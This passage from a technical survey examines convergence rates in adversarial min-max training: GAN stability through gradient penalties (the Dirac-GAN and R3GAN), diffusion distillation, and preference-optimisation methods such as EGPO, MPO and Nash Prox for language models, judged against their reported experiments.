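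There is less evidence on negative momentum. Gidel and colleagues report that their experiments on Gaussian mixtures, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST support using it, and they recommend including negative values in hyperparameter searches. They also note that some of the most successful GAN papers used no momentum.

### Changing the game

The other approach is to keep the optimiser and add attraction to the game itself. The standard example is the Dirac-GAN from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, in which each player has one parameter. All the real data are at x = 0. The generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator gives any point x the score ψx. The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

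f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

The discriminator is trained to score the generated point higher than the real one, so ψ moves towards the sign of θ, which pushes θ towards zero. But ψ keeps growing until θ reaches zero, so the push is strongest just as the generator matches the data, and the generator overshoots. The eigenvalues of J at the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0 are ±i/2, and in continuous time the players circle the equilibrium forever, as they do on xy.

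Images can produce the same problem because they occupy only a thin surface within the space of pixel values. Even if the generator reproduces the data perfectly, the loss doesn't prevent the discriminator from sloping in directions that lead off this surface, and such a slope pushes the generator away from the data. When real and generated data both spread over the whole space, local convergence can be proved under suitable assumptions. If the data are merely concentrated near a surface, the eigenvalues of J can still be very close to the imaginary axis.

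A *zero-centred gradient penalty* fixes this by charging the discriminator for any slope at the data. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so the penalty adds (r/2)ψ² to the discriminator's loss, where r is its weight. The rows of J become (0, ½) and (−½, r), and the eigenvalues are

λ = r/2 ± ½√(r² − 1).

For r between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues have real part r/2. The penalty adds curvature only for the discriminator, but the rotation in the dynamics spreads its effect to the generator. The eigenvalues also determine how many simultaneous gradient steps the players need near the equilibrium when each r is given its best constant step size.

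| Penalty weight r | Eigenvalues | Approximate steps for a thousandfold cut in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.50i | 1,375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.43i | 48 |
| 1 | 0.5, twice | 2 |
| 2 | 0.13 and 1.87 | 48 |
| 10 | 0.025 and 9.97 | 1,375 |

A weak penalty leaves too much rotation, while a strong one stops the rotation but keeps the discriminator's slope so close to zero that the generator gets little signal. The best penalty weight depends on the coupling strength, which is known here but not in a real GAN.

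The penalty in WGAN-GP doesn't work on the Dirac-GAN because it pushes the discriminator's slope towards one, so the generator keeps moving even after it has matched the data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* shows that neither WGAN-GP nor the original Wasserstein GAN converges on this example if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. Yet of the two losses Berard and colleagues measured, WGAN-GP had the better-placed eigenvalues. The Dirac-GAN proves that a method can fail, but it doesn't reliably predict how methods will rank on images.

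### R3GAN

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built an image generator, R3GAN, around a loss with a convergence proof. They wanted to avoid the many empirical tricks that had accumulated in GANs such as StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator. Their loss addresses two separate problems.

The first is *mode dropping*, where the generator leaves out part of the data. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, traced it to the classic loss, which evaluates real and generated samples separately. With two real examples, two generated points and a discriminator that always responds optimally, the generator's loss is −0.48 if both points match the same example. The global minimum, with one point on each example, is −0.69. To reach it, one point must leave the shared example, and the loss rises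 to −0.35 while that point matches neither example. The collapsed state is therefore a local minimum. With n distinct examples there are nⁿ − n! such minima, or about ten billion for n = 10.

The *relativistic pairing loss* instead compares each generated sample with a real one, through f(D(G(z)) − D(x)). The collapsed state and the intermediate state both have a loss of −0.35, so the generator can move from one to the other without increasing the loss. Sun and colleagues proved that every arrangement of the generated points has a path to the global minimum along which the loss never increases. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will follow such a path, and it doesn't give a convergence rate.

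Pairing also does nothing about rotation. On the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss differs from the classic one only by a constant, so the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues therefore add zero-centred penalties. The penalty on real data is called R1 and the one on generated data R2:

R1 = (r/2) E‖∇ₓD(x)‖² over real x, and R2 = the same expression over generated x.

They proved that with either penalty, small gradient steps converge at a linear rate from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. The discriminator is then constant around the data, so the generator's loss is flat. All the curvature comes from the discriminator, and every eigenvalue still gets a positive real part if the discriminator can detect any departure of the generator from the data. (Different weights can produce the same network,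 so the players converge to a set of equivalent equilibria instead of a single point.)

Huang and colleagues tested the loss on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, using a small network without normalisation layers. The divergence in the last column measures how unevenly the generator covers the 1,000 kinds.

| Loss | Kinds covered | Divergence from the uniform distribution |
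|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic, R1 only | Training diverged | – |

The relativistic loss with R1 alone provably converges when training starts near the equilibrium, but in experiments it diverged early in training at every penalty weight tried between 0.1 and 100. With R2 added, training did get near the equilibrium. A better local analysis cannot explain this difference. At the equilibrium, real and generated data have the same distribution, so the two penalties have the same second derivatives. Using both with weight r therefore gives the same J, and so the same local convergence rate, as using R1 alone with weight 2r.

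R1 alone can fail because it limits the discriminator's gradient only around real images, and generated images look nothing like these at the start of training. In the runs that diverged, the gradient exploded on the generated images, where R2 would have limited it. However, Huang and colleagues also trained a stripped-down StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces with R1 alone, and its training was stable.

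They improved that stripped-down network in stages, measuring FID after a short training run on FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Configuration | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual network | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

After full training, the last configuration reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The new loss accounts for only 0.81 of the 5.41 FID points gained after stripping, about 15%. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss made the other improvements possible by making training stable enough to change the network. That is plausible, but their sequence of tests doesn't include the modern network with the old loss.

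R3GAN still depends on careful tuning. During an initial phase, the penalty weight falls tenfold, and the learning rate and several other settings follow schedules. The starting weight is 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for FFHQ-256, which is 3,000 times as large. Setting Adam's averaging constant to 0.999, a common choice elsewhere, made training on ImageNet unstable. Applying the penalties only once every eight batches slightly worsened the scores on photographs and made training on StackedMNIST fail completely. The convergence theorem requires only a positive penalty weight and a small enough step, so it can't be used to choose these settings.

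### Why the rates don't predict a training run

Even when the players are close to a stationary point, using the rates requires constants that nobody has measured for a large GAN. Suppose the smallest real part and the smallest absolute value among the eigenvalues are both about a millionth of the largest absolute value. The local bound for EG then guarantees a thousandfold cut in distance to the stationary point only after about 55 million steps, a hundred times as many as in the runs of Chavdarova and colleagues. Runs as short as theirs could end long before the linear rate made a visible difference. If both values were instead about a hundredth of the largest absolute value, about 5,500 steps would be enough. We cannot determine which case applies from the largest eigenvalues, which are the practical ones to compute.

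Adam changes the local theory. Near a stationary point, noise dominates the gradients, so Adam divides each parameter's update by a roughly constant number. Each parameter then has its own effective learning rate, which multiplies the corresponding row of J and may change whether the point is stable. In the rotating-saddle game, for example, the stationary point attracts players who use equal step sizes, and the diagonal entries of J there are −1, 2 and 0. If θ₁ moves s times as fast as the other parameters, the first entry becomes −s. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which is now 2 − s. When s is above 2, this sum is negative, so at least one eigenvalue has a negative real part and the point is no longer stable.

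Different learning rates can also stabilise a point that is unstable according to J alone. This may be why Berard and colleagues found that Adam sometimes converged to unstable points, since they calculated stability from J without Adam's rescaling. Momentum and the different learning rates they gave the two players complicate the comparison further.

Minibatch noise normally keeps the players from settling at a point. Berard and colleagues found that the parameters kept moving around a region where ‖v‖ was small, so they averaged their path-angle plots over several nearby end points. The stochastic convergence theorems need shrinking steps, growing batches or variance reduction to remove this movement. But R3GAN's learning rate on photographs falls to a quarter of its initial value within the first fifth of training and then stays constant.

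The generators that Berard and colleagues examined also didn't reach the equilibrium in Huang and colleagues' proof. At that equilibrium, the generator's loss would be flat in every direction, but the losses of these generators had directions of strongly negative curvature. We can learn little about such a run from a bound on the distance to the equilibrium, even if the run produces an excellent generator.

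Testing a convergence rate would require tracking ‖v‖ or an estimate of the duality gap. FID is not a substitute, because it measures the images and not the players' position. It can also misjudge the images. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset behind the classifier that FID relies on, lowers FID without improving the results of perceptual studies. StyleGAN-XL, which uses such a discriminator, has a slightly better FID on CIFAR-10 than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), so it covers less of the variety in the data.

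### Adversarial losses after GANs

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, now set the standard for image quality. GANs are faster because they need only one pass through the network. On 64 × 64 face photographs, R3GAN reached an FID of 1.95 in one pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, took 79 passes to reach 2.39. Developers therefore speed up diffusion models by using adversarial losses to train a fast "student" to imitate a slow "teacher".

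Oganov, Bykov and colleagues (2025) did this with R3GAN's loss in *GAS*. They left the diffusion network unchanged and trained only the rule that combines its outputs, which has a few dozen parameters for four steps. A distillation loss trains the student to match the teacher's image from the same initial noise. A discriminator also compares the student's images with the teacher's, using the relativistic loss and both penalties.

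| Dataset | Passes through the network | FID without the adversarial loss | FID with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 64 × 64 | 4 | 10.70 | 7.86 |
| FFHQ, 64 × 64 | 10 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 4 | 5.92 | 4.48 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 10 | 2.25 | 2.31 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4 | 7.87 | 5.38 |

The adversarial loss helps most when the student has few steps and cannot match the teacher closely. The game between student and discriminator is much closer to the conditions of the local theorems than an ordinary GAN is. The student starts from a good numerical method, and the distillation loss pulls it towards the teacher whatever the discriminator does. Near a minimum of the distillation loss, this loss also adds curvature to the student's objective, which the generator's objective in the Dirac-GAN lacks. Oganov and colleagues did not measure eigenvalues or convergence rates,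 so this explanation of why the combination trains well remains a conjecture.

Adversarial training for robust classifiers has the same min-max form as GAN training but behaves differently, because the attack is usually computed from scratch for each batch, while a GAN's discriminator keeps its weights from one round to the next. The attack starts from the original inputs or a random point nearby and takes several gradient steps within the permitted limits. The classifier then trains on the result.

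This difference alone can stop the rotation. On f = xy, if y restarts from zero in every round and takes one ascent step of size s, then y = sx. The first player's descent step of size η then multiplies x by 1 − ηs. With both step sizes at 0.1, x falls to a thousandth of its starting value in 688 rounds, whereas the players never converge if both keep their positions between rounds. If the attack finds the true maximum each time, the classifier is minimising a single function, its worst-case loss, and the theory of ordinary non-convex minimisation largely applies.

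## What do the rates offer when language models are trained as players?

In adversarial training, restarting the attack can stop the rotation. Nash learning from human feedback has no such restart, because the language model is trained against a copy of itself that keeps everything it has learned. If people's preferences form a cycle, training can cycle too.

### Three answers in a cycle

In the three-answer cycle from earlier, people prefer answer 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 1 to 3, by two thirds to one third in each pair. Each entry of the matrix P is the probability that the row's answer is preferred to the column's, minus ½, so a positive entry means the row's answer usually wins.

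| P | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| Answer 2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Answer 3 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The usual reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer y a score r(y) and sets the probability that y beats y′ to 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))). Its best fit to the cycle gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts that each answer beats each of the others half the time. The uniform mixture of the three answers wins half of its comparisons against every policy, so it is the equilibrium.

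Now let a policy learn by self-play. It gives answer a with probability πₐ proportional to exp(θₐ), and the plain update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηPπₜ.

Each answer's score rises or falls depending on how it does against the current policy. If answer 1 is common, answer 2 gains. Once answer 2 is common, answer 3 gains, and then answer 1 again. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides, and it cycles among its own answers.

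In continuous time, log πₐ changes at the rate (Pπ)ₐ. The columns of P sum to zero, so the product π₁π₂π₃ stays constant and the policy follows a closed curve around the uniform mixture. With finite steps, the policy spirals outwards. Near the uniform mixture, the eigenvalues of J are about ±0.096i, so with η = 1 each turn takes about 65 steps and increases the policy's distance from the mixture by 35%.

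The average of all visited policies converges, but using it would require storing the past models. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) and the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) both prefer last-iterate guarantees.

### How a penalty adds the missing curvature

The penalty that keeps a policy near a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

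KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ πₐ log(πₐ/π_ref,ₐ),

and each player pays its own. Munos and colleagues defined this regularised game, and recent work such as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses it. The plain update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(Pπₜ − β(θₜ − θ_ref)).

The new term pulls the scores towards the reference and adds β to every eigenvalue of J. Without this term, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for any preferences and any number of answers, so adding it gives every eigenvalue a real part of β.

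The penalty also moves the equilibrium, unless the reference is already an equilibrium. Suppose the reference gives the three answers with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%. The last column below gives the number of plain steps with the best constant η, starting near the new equilibrium.

| β | Equilibrium with the penalty | Best reply's win rate against it | Steps for a thousandfold cut in distance |
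|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37%, 49%, 14% | 53.9% | 15 |
| 0.01 | 31%, 37%, 32% | 50.9% | 1,280 |
| 0.001 | 33%, 34%, 33% | 50.1% | 128,000 |

A weak penalty gives an equilibrium that reflects the preferences closely but takes longer to reach. Wang and colleagues use an earlier theorem that shows the same trade-off throughout the iterations. If the step size η is at most β/L², each step divides the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ηβ. Convergence is therefore linear, but it takes on the order of (L/β)² steps, as it does for the plain gradient method in any strongly monotone game.

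Wang and colleagues' method, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), keeps the penalty fairly strong and changes the reference policy instead. When the policy has nearly solved one regularised game, it becomes the reference for the next. Each round is a proximal point step, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. Wang and colleagues prove that the rounds lead to an equilibrium of the original game, but not how many rounds this takes.

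### Extragradient Preference Optimization

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, keep the reference fixed and add a trial step:

θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπₜ,

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ′.

Here π′ is the policy with scores θ′. The second line uses π′ only as the opponent and still computes the pull towards the reference from θₜ, whereas ordinary EG would compute both terms at the trial point. The difference hardly matters when β is small, and the trial step counteracts the rotation just as it does on xy. On the three games in the table, EGPO with η = 7 needs about 4, 29 and 46 steps near the equilibrium, and each step evaluates the preferences twice.

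With noise of variance σ² in each estimated preference, Zhou and colleagues prove that

E KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ KL(π*‖π₀) + 4σ² log(3n)/β,

where π* is the regularised equilibrium and n the number of possible answers. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), which would make it useless for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 64 tokens, n is about 10³²⁰.

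The dependence on n comes from a loose step in the proof. For four policies p, q, p′ and q′, the proof bounds (p − q)ᵀP(p′ − q′) by n times the product of Σₐ|pₐ − qₐ| and Σₐ|p′ₐ − q′ₐ|. The factor of n is unnecessary because no preference probability exceeds 1. Without it, the rest of the proof works for η up to 1/(β + 3). At β = 0.01, this guarantees that the KL divergence falls by a factor of 1,000 within about 2,100 updates, compared with 69,000 from the theorem for plain steps with L = 1.

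The noise term in the theorem does not contain η, so shorter steps do not reduce it. This too is probably an artefact of the proof. The penalty's pull is of order η and the noise is of order η², as in ordinary minimisation, so shorter steps should reduce the remaining error.

To bound the duality gap in the original game, which has no penalty, Zhou and colleagues assume exact preferences and a uniform reference. The penalty then never exceeds β log n, and removing it changes the gap by at most 2β log n. Setting β = ε/(4 log n) limits this change to ε/2. The linear rate brings the regularised gap below ε/2 in about 1/(ηβ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the total number of steps is of order 1/ε.

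This makes β depend on the target accuracy, and the guarantee holds only after training has run long enough for that target. Cai and colleagues report that gradually shrinking the penalty gives a guarantee at every step, but only at the rate T^(−1/4). Their method for converting averages into last iterates is faster, but averaging a single network's weights is not enough to make it play the average of its past policies.

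### From an update to a loss

To use EGPO on a network, one needs a loss whose gradient reproduces the update. Zhou and colleagues adapted identity preference optimisation (IPO), which fits differences in log-probability to differences in preference. For each prompt, the method draws two answers y and y′ uniformly from all answers, and a third, y″, from the opponent. A judge compares y and y′ with y″, and I(y, y″) is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The loss is the mean of

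[log(π(y)π_ref(y′)/(π(y′)π_ref(y))) − (I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″))/β]².

Suppose the policy is a table with one score per answer. The expected gradient is then (4/n)(θ − θ_ref − Pπ″/β), where π″ is the opponent, up to a constant added to every score, which doesn't change the policy. A gradient step with learning rate ηβn/4 is therefore exactly one line of EGPO, with the current policy as the opponent in the first line and the trial policy in the second. Many earlier methods instead define each new policy as the solution of an inner optimisation problem, which training can only approximate with a few gradient steps.

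### Other last-iterate guarantees

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, do without a penalty. They prove that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial period, provided some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. (Such games are harmonic, so the theorem of Lazarsfeld and colleagues also covers them.)

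This condition is very demanding for text because it implies that every possible answer, including gibberish, wins exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. The constants are also large. The bound on the initial period contains a factor of at least n⁸, or 100 million for ten answers, although Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are not tight. In simulations with ten answers, the duality gap fell linearly, while methods with a penalty stalled at a level that depended on β. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to fine-tune a language model.

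In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) allow for policies with shared parameters. They assume an approximate PŁ condition, under which a policy with a small gradient is nearly a best reply. Self-play then converges if the penalty is strong enough. To remove the need for a strong penalty, they add a second one that pulls the policy towards its state at the start of the current round. The practical version, Nash Prox, instead pulls the policy towards one given by a slowly moving average of the weights.

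| Method | Last-iterate guarantee, regularised game | Last-iterate guarantee, original game | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | Linear down to an error of order η/β | None | Tables |
| MPO, Wang and colleagues | Linear, order (L/β)² steps | Convergence without a rate | Tables |
| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues | Linear | Order 1/ε steps | Tables |
| Optimistic weights, Chen and colleagues | – | Linear after an initial period, under the condition above | Tables |
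| Proximal self-play, Tiapkin and colleagues | Order 1/ε to 1/ε² steps with sampled comparisons | None | Parameterised, under a PŁ condition |

The last row comes closest to practice, but we can't use its theorem to predict the length of a run because, for softmax policies, its constants contain a factor that grows about as fast as e^(3/β). At β = 0.01, the value Tiapkin and colleagues used in their small experiments, the factor is about 10¹³⁰.

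### What changes when the policy is a network

When scores are stored in a table, training can raise one answer's score without changing the others, but a network computes all the scores from the same weights. Near an equilibrium, this sharing multiplies J by another matrix, and the eigenvalues of the product need not have real part β. With EGPO's loss, some of these real parts can become negative if β is small and the equilibrium probabilities are uneven, and the equilibrium then repels the policy.

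Tiapkin and colleagues saw a problem of this kind when they trained small networks on games with 100 answers and randomly drawn preferences. EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training, and Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium. The trial step worked well on rock-paper-scissors with three scores, especially early on.

Sampling is another mismatch. Answers drawn uniformly from all strings of tokens would be meaningless, so Zhou and colleagues drew y and y′ from the current policy at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely. They also used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the exact correspondence requires a learning rate proportional to n.

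The theorem allows for random errors in the preferences but not systematic ones. If a preference model's probabilities are off by up to five percentage points, the exact equilibrium of its game may lose 55% of comparisons judged by real people. A linear rate helps the policy reach that equilibrium, but getting closer to it does not correct the model's errors.

### Is it the rate that helps?

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from a safety dataset, using β = 0.1 and ten epochs for each method. A second Gemma model supplied the preferences and judged the results on 100 test prompts, with ten answers per prompt. "Plain update" below means EGPO without the trial step.

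| Method | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, IPO loss | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Plain update, IPO loss | 72.8% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 51–53% |
| IPO with all answers drawn from the current policy | 66.8% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 55.2% | 74% |

The comparison with the plain update is the most informative, because the two methods share the loss, the penalty, the sampling and the optimiser. After three epochs, EGPO won 74.4% of comparisons with the reference, more than the plain update reached in all ten. We would expect this if the trial step speeds up convergence. However, in the simulations with tables, the two methods performed about equally at the larger values of β, so the theory for tables doesn't explain why EGPO did better at β = 0.1. The two versions of Nash-MD differ by almost 18 points,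 so the choice of implementation had a larger effect than the trial step.

It isn't clear that there was any rotation to correct. MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference, so these three policies have a consistent order with no cycle. Zhou and colleagues describe the preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Those results show only that a single score per policy cannot reproduce the sizes of the wins.

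Other experiments suggest that which equilibrium a method reaches matters at least as much as how fast it gets there. Wang and colleagues compared MPO, which uses a moving reference, with a version that kept the reference fixed. The fixed version did clearly worse, even though it has a linear guarantee and MPO has no guaranteed rate for the original game. This fits the theory that the fixed penalty holds the policy at the wrong equilibrium, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a moving reference lets the policy get further towards whatever the preference model rewards.

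The same ambiguity affects Nash Prox. Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a separate, larger model as the judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the judge changed its choice when the order of the answers was reversed.

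At their best settings, Nash Prox and online IPO had almost the same total penalty weight (0.011 and 0.01). But Nash Prox's penalty for moving away from the fixed reference had a weight of only 0.001, a tenth of online IPO's, and the other 0.01 tied it to the moving average. The two methods were therefore approaching different equilibria. The search over settings also included online IPO with a weight of 0.001, which did no better than 0.01, so the moving average may have helped by making a weak penalty toward the fixed reference usable. Online DPO diverged on the games with 100 answers, but on the language model it won 52.8% of comparisons against online IPO.

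None of these language-model experiments tracked the duality gap or the distance to equilibrium. A win rate against the reference can't replace these measures, because it covers only one fixed opponent. A closer test of the rates would estimate the gap throughout the run by training a copy of the model to beat each saved policy, as with GANs. It would also use the same loss and penalty for every method.
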